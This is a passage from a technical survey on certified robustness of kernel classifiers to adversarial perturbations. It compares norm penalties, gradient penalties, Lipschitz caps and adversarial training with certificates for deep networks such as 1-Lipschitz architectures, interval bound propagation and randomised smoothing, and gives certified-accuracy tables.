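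For the equidistant points, 4σ apart, a feature perturbation of length 0.0041 is enough to change the class of a training point. The shortest input perturbation that changes it has length 0.91σ and moves the feature vector by 0.82, about 200 times as far. The feature perturbation is parallel to f wherever the training point lies, but an input perturbation can only move the feature vector along the curved set of feature vectors of actual inputs.

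In input space, the equivalence thus becomes an inequality. The norm penalty still limits the damage an attack can do, but it may reduce accuracy by guarding against feature-space perturbations that no change to the input can produce. Yadav and colleagues call the feature-space ball "often over-conservative" and point out that Xu and colleagues gave no empirical evidence of robustness.

### Training against feature perturbations directly

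Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, choose the feature-space attacker because the worst attack has an exact formula. They use the squared loss and give every training point its own budget δ. The attacker pushes the score away from the label by δ‖f‖, so the worst-case loss is

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

Ridge regression adds its norm penalty outside the square, unlike the new loss, (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)². To minimise the new loss, Ribeiro and colleagues use the fact that (a + b)² is the minimum of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1, attained at η = a/(a + b). Here a is the residual |y − f(x)| and b is δ‖f‖. With each point's η fixed, the problem is a weighted ridge regression, which has an exact solution. The algorithm alternates between solving this regression and updating the η values, and usually converges within a few rounds.

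Substituting the best η shows how the method adapts to noise. The penalty on ‖f‖² in the weighted regression is

δ² + δ · (average residual)/‖f‖.

Noisier labels leave larger residuals, which automatically raise the penalty. Ordinary ridge regression needs an estimate of the noise level or cross-validation to adjust its penalty to the noise. In simulations with a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, the default δ performed about as well as ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty, for both smooth and non-smooth target functions.

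Ribeiro and colleagues also bound the average squared difference between the fitted function and the true one at the training inputs. If the true function has norm R and the noise has size s, the difference is at most

4(2sR/δ + R²)(δ + γ)²,

where γ measures how closely a function of norm 1 can follow the noise. For Gaussian noise and a shift-invariant kernel, γ is of order 1/√n. Choosing δ = γ turns the bound into 32sRδ + 16R²δ², which falls like 1/√n with noise and like 1/n without it.

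This choice of δ suits prediction but offers little protection against attacks. If δ = 1/√n, 60,000 examples give δ ≈ 0.0041, which covers input perturbations only up to 0.0041σ. To defend against attacks of a fixed size, δ has to stay at that size as the dataset grows.

The objective favours certified margins at the training points. With labels ±1, a training point whose worst-case loss is below 1 has a normalised margin above δ, since |y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖ < 1 implies y f(x) > δ‖f‖. Ribeiro and colleagues report good performance with and without attacks, but they study regression, so their results don't show whether a classifier's certified radii grow.

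The conversion from δ to an input radius should use the kernel-distance formula above, because the published conversion table appears to have δ where the derivation gives δ². For a Gaussian kernel and δ = 0.1, the table's formula gives a radius of 0.32σ instead of 0.10σ, more than three times what the proof supports.

### Penalising the gradient at the training points

The Cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko targets the quantity in the denominator of their 2017 certificate. For K classes and n training points it is

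Ω(f) = (1/(nK²)) Σᵢ Σₗ Σₘ ‖∇fₗ(xᵢ) − ∇fₘ(xᵢ)‖²,

where l and m run over the classes. Adding the same function to every class score changes neither this penalty nor the cross-entropy loss nor the predictions. A penalty on each score's own slope would lack this property and would penalise steepness that has no effect on the predicted class.

For a kernel classifier, the gradient difference at xᵢ is a sum of the fixed vectors ∇k(xᵣ, xᵢ), each multiplied by a difference of weights. It is therefore linear in the weights, so its squared length is convex. The cross-entropy loss is also convex in the weights, so every local minimum of the training objective is global. Neural networks lack this property because their gradients contain products of weights from different layers.

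Hein and Andriushchenko claim in their introduction that Cross-Lipschitz regularisation improves both guarantees and attack distances. In the MNIST experiment, the Cross-Lipschitz model had the largest attack distance of the three kernel models and, by a narrow margin, the lowest test error. Its average guarantee, the certified radius, was 22% larger than without a penalty but 22% smaller than with the norm penalty.

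Some of these differences may come from the bandwidth, because each model used the one that gave it the lowest test error. The certificate also bounds the gradient term by term, which could explain why the two measures disagree. This bound becomes looser as the weights grow, and the gradient penalty does not limit the weights directly. Large weights of opposite sign on neighbouring points, which the norm penalty discourages, nearly cancel in the gradient but still inflate the bound.

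Another limitation is that the penalty acts only at the training points. When these points are many bandwidths apart, each one lies on the nearly flat peak of its own Gaussian bump, so the penalty is close to zero no matter how steep the score is between them.

A larger attack distance isn't always an improvement. For one test image of a 1, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1.2 made the norm-penalised classifier predict a 7. The Cross-Lipschitz classifier changed its prediction to 8 only at length 3.5, and by then the image looked like something between a 1 and an 8. Hein and Andriushchenko consider the new prediction correct. A classifier that still predicted a 1 well beyond that point would be too insensitive to changes in the image.

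Hein and Andriushchenko also applied the penalty to neural networks. With one hidden layer, it improved both the guarantees and the attack distances on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the guarantees were not significantly better. For residual networks with 32 layers of parameters, it made attack distances on CIFAR-10 two to three times as large as weight decay or dropout did, but test error was slightly higher and training took ten times as long. This last result shows only resistance to attack, because they had no certificate for networks this deep.

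### Capping the Lipschitz constant during training

A penalty at the training points does not limit the slope elsewhere. Cranko and colleagues limit it everywhere by requiring their eigenvalue bound on the Lipschitz constant to stay below a cap L. The partial derivatives of f are linear in the weights, so this constraint is convex, and training with a convex loss remains a convex problem.

They justify the cap by a theorem about distributional robustness, which means keeping the expected loss low on every data distribution close to the observed one. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that the data have to move to turn one into the other. An attacker with an average budget r can move one image a long way and leave the others alone, much like the attacker with a shared budget in the support vector machine result. The theorem states that

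worst-case expected loss ≤ average loss + r · Lip(loss),

where Lip(loss) is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input. The two sides are equal if the loss is a convex function of the input, as it is for a linear classifier with the hinge loss. A kernel classifier's loss is not convex in the input, so a gap can open between the two sides, and Cranko and colleagues bound the gap by how far the loss departs from convexity. An attacker who moves every input by at most r stays within the average budget, so the right-hand side also bounds the loss under ordinary attacks.

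In a two-class example, suppose the average hinge loss is 0.05 and the score's Lipschitz constant is 100. A misclassified image has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the share of training images that an attacker can get misclassified is at most 0.05 + 100r. For r = 0.001 this bound is 15%, but for r = 0.01 it is 105%, which guarantees nothing. Because the theorem bounds an average, it also doesn't identify which images are safe.

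Cranko and colleagues set L to 100 in their experiments with ℓ2 attacks and to 1,000 for ℓ∞ attacks, following earlier work on networks. A Lipschitz cap of 100 on the whole vector of scores guarantees a radius of m/(√2 · 100) at margin m. At a margin of 1, where their multi-class hinge loss reaches zero, the guaranteed radius is 0.007, while their ℓ2 attacks had budgets from 1 to 6.

The cap may also have had little effect on the trained classifiers. For a classifier fitted to 60,000 arbitrarily labeled points, each 4σ from every other, the eigenvalue bound is about 123 when σ = 2, the bandwidth used for MNIST. That is only a quarter above the cap, and real digits are easier to fit.

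All the published accuracies were measured under attack. Cranko and colleagues ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent against capped Gaussian and inverse-kernel machines and two kinds of Parseval network, whose training keeps every layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1. The Gaussian machine was more accurate than both networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The inverse-kernel machine did about as well as the weaker network. The comparison did not include a Gaussian machine trained without the cap, so the advantage could come from the kernel instead of the smoothness training.

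For CIFAR-10, the inputs were 512 features computed by a trained residual network, and the attack changed these features. A small change to the pixels might move the features much farther than the tested budgets. Robustness to feature changes therefore doesn't imply robustness to pixel changes without a bound on the residual network's Lipschitz constant.

The trained models also lack a proven Lipschitz constant. To save time, Cranko and colleagues replaced random sampling with a local search for the input where the model is steepest, and added that input to the landmarks after each round of training. This method needed about a tenth as many landmarks, but they left its theoretical analysis to future work. With a Gaussian kernel, we could compute the eigenvalue bound exactly after training and use it to certify the model.

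Cranko and colleagues argue that the Gaussian machine's gradients are not masked, because larger budgets led to more successful attacks and unbounded attacks nearly always succeeded. With an ℓ2 budget of 8, they turned each of ten MNIST digits into every other digit. They also observe that an attacker learns little from the gradient about how to change the class, which they consider a reason for the robustness. Han and Rubinstein also found uninformative gradients in narrow-kernel machines, but a better attack then broke those machines every time.

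### Adversarial training with kernel derivatives

Adversarial training in input space requires the worst perturbation of each training input, and for a kernel classifier, finding it is a non-convex problem. Yadav and colleagues approximate the score near each training point by a straight line, which turns the worst-case loss into

ℓ(f(xᵢ)) + ε |ℓ′(f(xᵢ))| · ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖_q,

where ε is the attack size, ℓ′ is the slope of the loss and q gives the dual norm. They add the usual penalty on ‖f‖².

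This objective depends on f through its gradients at the training points as well as its values there. Both are inner products of f with fixed functions in the RKHS, namely k(xᵢ, ·) and its partial derivatives. By the same argument as for the representer theorem, the minimiser therefore has the form

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + Σ ⟨βᵢ, ∇k(x, xᵢ)⟩,

with the gradient taken in the second argument. For a Gaussian kernel, each derivative term is zero at xᵢ and has opposite signs on either side of it, so it tilts the score there without changing its value. A two-class model of 60,000 images with 784 pixels has 47 million coefficients instead of 60,000. The kernel must be twice differentiable, which rules out the Laplace kernel.

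The problem isn't yet convex, because the slope of the loss multiplies the gradient of the score. Yadav and colleagues replace the slope with its largest value, which is 1 for the logistic loss. For two classes and ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty is then ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁, and the whole objective is convex. The replacement gives the gradient the same weight whether a prediction is confident or uncertain. At a score of 3 on the correct side, the logistic loss has a slope of 0.047, so the convex version penalises the gradient 21 times as much as the linearised loss does.

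When there are several classes, each training point gets one direction in input space that all class scores share. With ten classes, this reduces the number of coefficients from 471 million to 48 million, but the set of allowed functions is no longer convex. The algorithm has to return to this set every few passes through the data, and it solves that step only approximately.

Adversarial training made the Gaussian logistic machine harder to attack. In an image-by-image comparison on FashionMNIST, with training at ε = 8/255, attacks on it needed the largest perturbations of any model tested. It also had the lowest clean accuracy of the 13 models compared. The perturbation sizes come from the same cross-entropy attacks that may overestimate the robustness of other kernel machines.

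They don't include a certified radius, and the training objective doesn't imply one, because its straight-line approximation ignores curvature. At x = −0.2, the toy classifier's score is almost flat, so the linearised loss hardly changes even for an attack of size 1.3, which is large enough to cross the boundary 1.2 away. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on a 784-pixel image can have an ℓ2 length of 0.88. Yadav and colleagues searched over bandwidths from 0.5 to 4 for this type of model. At a bandwidth of 0.5, such an attack spans almost two bandwidths, which is far enough for curvature to matter.

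### Deep networks as members of an RKHS

Bietti and colleagues extend the norm penalty to deep convolutional networks. They use a multi-layer kernel whose RKHS contains networks of a given architecture, provided the networks use a smooth approximation of ReLU. The kernel's feature map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the RKHS norm of such a network bounds its slope. The norm has no usable formula here, so they approximate it from below and above.

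The norm ‖f‖ is the largest inner product of f with any vector of length at most 1, so taking the maximum over only some of these vectors gives a lower approximation. One choice is the differences Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) with δ no longer than 1. Their inner product with f is f(x + δ) − f(x), so the maximum is the largest change in score that an attack of length at most 1 can cause on any input. Another lower approximation is the largest gradient norm of f. In training, Bietti and colleagues search only the current batch of images and use five gradient steps to find each δ, which lowers the value further.

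This penalty doesn't depend on the labels, unlike adversarial training. Adversarial training stops penalising changes in the score once they no longer affect the loss, so the score can stay steep where predictions are already confident.

The upper approximation increases with the spectral norm of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. Only an upper approximation can support a certificate, because a network with a small lower approximation can still have a large norm.

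In the main experiments, Bietti and colleagues trained an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 40 steps of ℓ2-bounded projected gradient descent. Adversarial training tended to work best among the networks with high clean accuracy, while the penalty on score changes sometimes helped against large perturbations. Limiting the spectral norms did not make the networks robust by itself, but it improved results when added to adversarial training. Combined methods also helped when training data was scarce. With 1,000 training images and data augmentation, clean accuracy was 51.2% with weight decay and 56.0% with a gradient penalty plus spectral limits.

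As adversarial training became stronger, the lower approximation fell but the product of the spectral norms rose. A certificate that divides the margin by this product would have shrunk unless the margins had grown as fast, even though the networks became harder to attack. Bietti and colleagues suggest that separating whole balls around the training images requires a more complex function than separating the images themselves. The networks may then be stable only near the training data, and proving that a test image is safe would require computationally intensive local verification. Both approximations were better controlled with the separate penalties on score changes or gradients.

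Bietti and colleagues also prove that the error rate on new data under attacks of length ε is at most the share of training points whose normalised margin is below a threshold slightly above 2ε, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. For a kernel classifier, we know the norm and can compute these margins exactly (with ε/σ in place of ε for a Gaussian kernel). For their networks, Bietti and colleagues divided the margins by a lower approximation of the norm. This makes the normalised margins too large, so they can help compare penalty strengths but can't certify an error rate.

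## How do kernel certificates compare with certificates for deep networks?

Deep networks, like kernel classifiers, have scores that are easy to compute at one input but hard to bound over a region. Most work on certifying networks uses one of three methods. Some researchers build networks whose Lipschitz constant they know in advance, which resembles using the RKHS norm for a kernel classifier. Others compute the range of the scores over a box of inputs, as SAVer does for support vector machines. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a certified radius from the vote.

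### Lipschitz constants, layer by layer

A typical network passes its input through a chain of layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix and then applies a simple function such as ReLU to every coordinate. If layer k stretches distances by a factor of at most Lₖ, then

Lip(F) ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

For a matrix, the largest stretching factor is the spectral norm, and ReLU never increases distances, so the product is easy to compute. It is usually far too large, because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is 100, so the certified radius is a hundredth of the correct one.

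Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer of ReLU units, so no known algorithm does it in a reasonable time for every network. The slope depends on which of the n units are on, and there can be up to 2ⁿ such patterns. If all output weights are 1 and uᵣ is the vector of input weights of unit r, the squared slope is the sum of ⟨uᵣ, uₘ⟩ over all pairs of units that are on. For any graph with one vertex per unit, we can choose the vectors so that this sum equals, up to a negligible error, the number of edges between the "on" vertices and the "off" vertices. Finding the steepest slope therefore solves the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

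If a network's output changes steeply near an input, a better estimate of its Lipschitz constant wouldn't give it a large certified radius there. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a conventional network, ResNet-56, around a CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls from 10.2 at the image to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

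Such 1-Lipschitz networks mostly use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so every factor in the product is 1. The certified ℓ2 radius is then the margin divided by √2. For example, if a network outputs its two input coordinates as the scores of two classes, the margin at the input (3, 1) is 2 and the certified radius is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, which is exactly the distance to the line where the scores are equal.

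Gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal by itself. The Parseval networks in Cranko and colleagues' comparison add a penalty that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality, but the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal. Other methods learn an unrestricted matrix θ and compute an orthogonal matrix from it, for instance the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For 2 × 2 matrices, this gives a rotation whose angle is determined by θ. Another option is to change the optimiser so that each step goes from one orthogonal matrix to another.

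Even with a known Lipschitz constant, small margins certify only small radii, so the training loss has to enlarge the margins. Certifying a radius ε requires a margin above √2 ε, which is about 0.2 for ε = 36/255, a standard radius for these networks. A common method subtracts √2 ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss. If the correct class still has the highest score, the prediction is certified at radius ε.

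*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the largest 1-Lipschitz networks so far. They have one to two billion parameters, while earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had fewer than 100 million. The layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, shift some features to neighbouring positions in the image and take the absolute value of some coordinates. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs. The optimiser updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a matrix exponential, approximated by the first few terms of its series. After each pass through the data, it replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix. This takes little enough computation to train networks of this size on ImageNet.

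These guarantees also depend on correct software. Many programs estimate the spectral norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that GloRo, a widely used certifier, certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed. They also caution that low-precision arithmetic during training, which LipNeXt uses, can affect whether the stated constant is valid.

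Attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have proposed modified versions with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Bounds on the scores over a box

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it and computes the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, then multiplying by a matrix W gives midpoints Wc and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. ReLU is applied separately to the two ends of each range. The prediction is safe if the correct class's score minus each other class's score stays positive throughout the final range.

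Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and the score

ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) + 1.2.

If x lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5. IBP therefore gives a lower limit of 0 − 1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3 for the score, which is negative and so doesn't certify the prediction. The true score is x + 0.2, which is at least 0.7. As with SAVer's intervals, the bound is loose because IBP treats x as if it could take different values in different terms.

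Linear bounds, which resemble SAVer's affine forms, keep the dependence on x. Both units in the example stay on over the whole range, so a linear bound is exact. When a unit's input could have either sign, a branch-and-bound verifier can split on the unit instead of the pixels, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Each split can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network is safe in a given region is NP-complete, so some inputs will exceed any practical time limit.

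In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed up to 1,000 seconds to verify each image. Verifying their selected networks for one training method and one attack size on CIFAR-10 took 1,311 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours and produced the same ranking of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy.

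Certified training makes verification easier by including the bounds in the loss. It computes the cross-entropy from the worst-case scores within the IBP bounds, rather than the scores at the image, so gradient descent tightens the bounds. Training with linear bounds usually produces worse networks than training with IBP, even though the linear bounds are tighter. This may be because, as Jovanović and colleagues proposed, tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

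IBP alone tends to overestimate the worst loss, and training on attacked images underestimates it, so recent methods combine them. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher network on attacked images. A student network with the same architecture then learns to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones. The student's loss is

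(1 − α) · (mismatch with the teacher) + α · (IBP loss).

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised clean accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first but collapsed when α became too small.

### Votes over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, even one with no usable Lipschitz constant. It classifies many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ added, and predicts the most common class. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original one.

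Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that a noisy copy receives the most common class and the second most common class, and let G be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The certified ℓ2 radius is

r = (τ/2) · (G⁻¹(p_A) − G⁻¹(p_B)).

With τ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this gives r ≈ 0.64.

The formula follows from a Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier and any class with probability p(x), the function G⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/τ. Moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies. Among all regions that contain 90% of the cloud, a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to the movement loses probability fastest. When τ is 0.5, that boundary is 0.64 from the input, so the cloud must move by 0.64 before half of it lies outside. The certified radius is therefore exact for a linear base classifier, and a boundary of any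 other shape can only be farther away.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a common setting of 10,000 noisy copies per image, with a chance of up to 0.1% that the image's certificate is invalid. Even if the network gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.20τ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 3.81τ. Large radii therefore need strong noise, which makes images harder to classify.

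An ordinary classifier performs poorly here because it isn't robust to Gaussian noise, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out. Early methods trained the classifier on noisy images. Carlini and colleagues instead removed the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures, and then passed the result to an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows this method with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet images.

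Diffusion models are slow, and they have to run on every noisy copy. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) use a single network that classifies noisy images directly. They first train it to produce similar internal representations for versions of the same image with slightly different amounts of noise, then fine-tune it with class labels. Their largest model takes 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. DensePure, the slowest diffusion method in their comparison, takes 52 minutes with a tenth as many noisy copies.

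### Certified accuracies from 2025 and 2026

The table shows the strongest results from Hu and colleagues for 1-Lipschitz networks, from Melis and colleagues for certified training, and from Lei and colleagues for smoothing. Accuracies are percentages, listed in the same order as the radii.

| Family | Data set | Radii | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2: 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 | 92.7 | 81.7, 68.6, 55.8 |
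| 1-Lipschitz | ImageNet | ℓ2: 36/255, 1 | 57.0, 41.0 | 41.2, 22.4 |
| Certified training | MNIST | ℓ∞: 0.1, 0.3 | 99.3, 98.9 | 98.5, 94.0 |
| Certified training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞: 2/255, 8/255 | 79.2, 53.7 | 65.1, 35.8 |
| Certified training | TinyImageNet | ℓ∞: 1/255 | 40.1 | 28.2 |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2: 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 83.6 | 73.4, 61.4, 48.0, 39.2 |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | ℓ2: 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 77.4 | 64.0, 51.2, 40.0 |

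For smoothing, clean accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy at radius zero. The 1-Lipschitz and smoothing papers have no MNIST results, and the certified-training papers have none on the full ImageNet.

Some older methods still lead at particular radii. SortNet, an earlier network that is 1-Lipschitz for ℓ∞, certifies 40.4% of CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An ensemble of ten smoothed classifiers from 2021 certifies 52.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75. The ImageNet figures for smoothing may not be the best available either, because Lei and colleagues re-ran Carlini and colleagues' method with a classifier that has 81.4% clean accuracy. The classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy might well have certified more images.

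Progress has been uneven. In 2021, a 1-Lipschitz network certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 at 36/255. LipNeXt now certifies 73.2% without extra training images, and the 81.7% in the table with images generated by a diffusion model. Smoothing certified 43% of CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 in 2019 and now certifies 61.4%. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, however, carefully tuned plain IBP training certifies 35.3%, only half a point less than the newest method. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at these larger radii has stalled.

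Kaulen and colleagues also found that the certified-training figures are biased because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. When they tuned on images held out from the training set instead, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy was worse for every method they tested. Better tuning also raised one older method's clean and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by about two points each, which is more than the gap between the leading methods on that dataset.

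Rows from different families use different norms for their radii, but we can convert some of them. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees 2.3/255. At ℓ∞ radii close to 2/255, the certified accuracies are 55.8% for the 1-Lipschitz network, 61.4% for smoothing and 65.1% for certified training. The three approaches are much closer than they appear in the table, even though only certified training targets ℓ∞ perturbations.

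Other differences are harder to correct for. Lei and colleagues certified 500 test images per data set, so sampling alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points. They also fine-tuned a separate model for each noise level, so accuracies at different radii may come from different classifiers. LipNeXt's two ImageNet results also come from separately trained networks, one for each radius.

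### Kernels and networks in one table

| Method | What the proof bounds | Global or local | Certain or probabilistic | Cost per input | Largest data set | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RKHS norm | Slope of each score difference | Global | Certain | Class scores only | No image results | None reported |
| Gradient bound of Hein and Andriushchenko | Slope in a ball | Local | Certain | Sums over all pairs of training points | MNIST | None reported; average ℓ2 radius up to 0.058 |
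| SAVer | Range of scores in a box | Local | Certain, including rounding | 0.42 seconds | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1: about 16% |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Slope of the whole score vector | Global | Certain in exact arithmetic | One run of the network | ImageNet | ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255: 41.2% |
| Certified training with branch and bound | Range of score differences in a box | Local | Certain in exact arithmetic | Up to 1,000 seconds | TinyImageNet | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1: 98.5% |
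| Randomised smoothing | Rate at which the vote can change | Global constant, with a vote at each input | 99.9% confidence | 100,000 runs of the network | ImageNet | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5: 64.0% |

MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is the only setting in the table where a kernel method and a network method share a data set, a norm and a radius. The network is certified on 98.5% of the test images, while SAVer certifies about 16% for the support vector machines. Part of the difference comes from training, which was ordinary for the support vector machines and certified for the network. Training can have a large effect. For example, the network's teacher classified 98.97% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, but Melis and colleagues couldn't verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

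Ten images are too few to tell whether kernel machines are easier to certify than networks without certified training, though the result might suggest it. If the verifier could handle 16% of all images, it would still fail on all ten about 17% of the time.

For ℓ2 perturbations the kernel results are weaker still. Hein and Andriushchenko's best average radius on MNIST is 0.058, less than half the radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141 at which LipNeXt certifies four-fifths of the much harder CIFAR-10 images. An average radius can't be compared directly with accuracy certified at a fixed radius, and nobody has published the distribution of radii for the kernel models that a direct comparison would need.

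Smoothing could also certify a kernel classifier without using the RKHS norm. With 60,000 training points, classifying 100,000 noisy copies of an image would require computing six billion similarities. Gaussian kernels may tolerate this noise fairly well. On MNIST with σ = 5, noise of standard deviation 0.25 adds about 49 to the squared distance between an image and every training point. This shrinks all similarities by roughly the same factor and leaves the ranking of the scores mostly intact. Beyond this shared change, the similarity to a training point at distance 9 varies by only about 9%. That variation could still matter if the score depends on large weights that nearly cancel. The kernel experiments described above don't test this.

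### The RKHS norm as a layer norm

The kernel bound ‖f‖ · Lip(Φ) has the same form as the product of layer norms for a network with two layers. The feature map is a fixed first layer, and f is a linear second layer that training adjusts. For kernels that come from random networks, this is literally true. Reverdi and colleagues write every function in such an RKHS as

f(x) = E[u(w, b) · a(⟨w, x⟩ + b)],

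where w and b are the random weights of a hidden neuron, a is the activation function and u gives the output weight of each neuron. The RKHS norm of f is the smallest root-mean-square value of u that produces f, so it measures the size of the output layer.

Their general bound for these functions is the product of this norm, the root-mean-square length of w and the Lipschitz constant of a. For Gaussian weights of standard deviation γ on 784 pixels, the root-mean-square length is 28γ. With ReLU activations, the exact Lipschitz constant of the feature map is γ/√2, about 40 times smaller. Most of this gap arises because the general bound covers the case where every neuron's weight vector points in the direction of the perturbation, whereas random vectors point in all directions.

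The RKHS norm and the product of layer norms are both global, since a single number covers every input. Both are usually loose after ordinary training, but for different reasons. The product of layer norms is loose because a network's layers rarely stretch the same direction, and the error multiplies with depth. If the bound overestimates by a factor of 2 at each of ten layers, the product is about 1,000 times too large. The bound for a Gaussian-kernel classifier has only two factors, 1/σ and the RKHS norm. The first is exact, so all the looseness comes from the RKHS norm, which adds up variation from every part of the input space.

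Neither quantity has to shrink when a classifier becomes harder to attack, as Bietti and colleagues found for the product of layer norms.

### Why networks pulled ahead

Most of the networks in the table were trained to improve their certificates, which can reduce clean accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher network of Melis and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 73.6%, while the certified student has 53.7%. But the student's certified accuracy of 35.8% is less than a point below its accuracy under AutoAttack (36.7%), so a better proof could certify almost no additional images. For the 2017 kernel classifiers, by contrast, the attack distance was at least 33 times the certified radius.

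Kernel researchers have mostly computed certificates after ordinary training. Support vector machines, which maximise the smallest normalised margin, are a partial exception, but people usually choose the kernel and penalty strength for clean accuracy. Cranko and colleagues limited the slope during training but published no certified accuracies.

Training for the norm certificate also has a limit that 1-Lipschitz networks avoid. For the 60,000 arbitrarily labelled points, each 4σ from every other, the largest radius that the norm certificate can guarantee at every training point is 0.0041σ. The distance-based score behind the nearest-neighbour certificate has Lipschitz constant 1 and certifies 2σ at every training point, nearly 500 times as much. However, this score has kinks, so it isn't in the Gaussian RKHS.

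Some networks can approximate such a distance function. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that certain 1-Lipschitz networks, including ReLU networks with shortcut connections between layers, can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. They know of no such result for networks with several outputs. The proofs don't guarantee that training will find the right function or that its margins will be large on new images.

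More training data and larger models have also raised the certified accuracy of deep networks. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images added about five points. A network can train on more images without growing, but an exact kernel machine needs a weight for each image and usually a table of similarities between all pairs. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the table would have 1.6 trillion entries. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the layers four times as wide, although going beyond 64 layers brought no further gain.

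### Where kernels are simpler

A Gaussian-kernel classifier has a known Lipschitz bound without any special architecture, because explicit formulas give both the feature map's Lipschitz constant and the RKHS norm. Computing the bound therefore doesn't require power iteration, which can make a bound invalid if it stops before converging.

Kernel classifiers are also simpler to train, because the training problem is convex with the usual losses and a norm penalty. Certified training of networks isn't convex, and its results depend on many interacting settings, including the schedule for increasing the attack size and the weights of the losses. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials for each method and benchmark to explore these settings.

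The margin loss of 1-Lipschitz networks even has a convex counterpart for kernels. To aim for an ℓ2 radius r in a two-class problem, we can minimise the hinge loss subject to

‖f‖ ≤ σ/r.

Every training point with zero loss then has a score of at least 1 on the correct side, so its certified radius, σρ, is at least r. For MNIST with σ = 5 and a target radius of 0.5, the norm must be at most 10. The classifier is an ordinary support vector machine, except that the desired radius, not the validation accuracy, determines how strongly training penalises the norm. The published kernel experiments described above don't include certified accuracy for a classifier trained this way.
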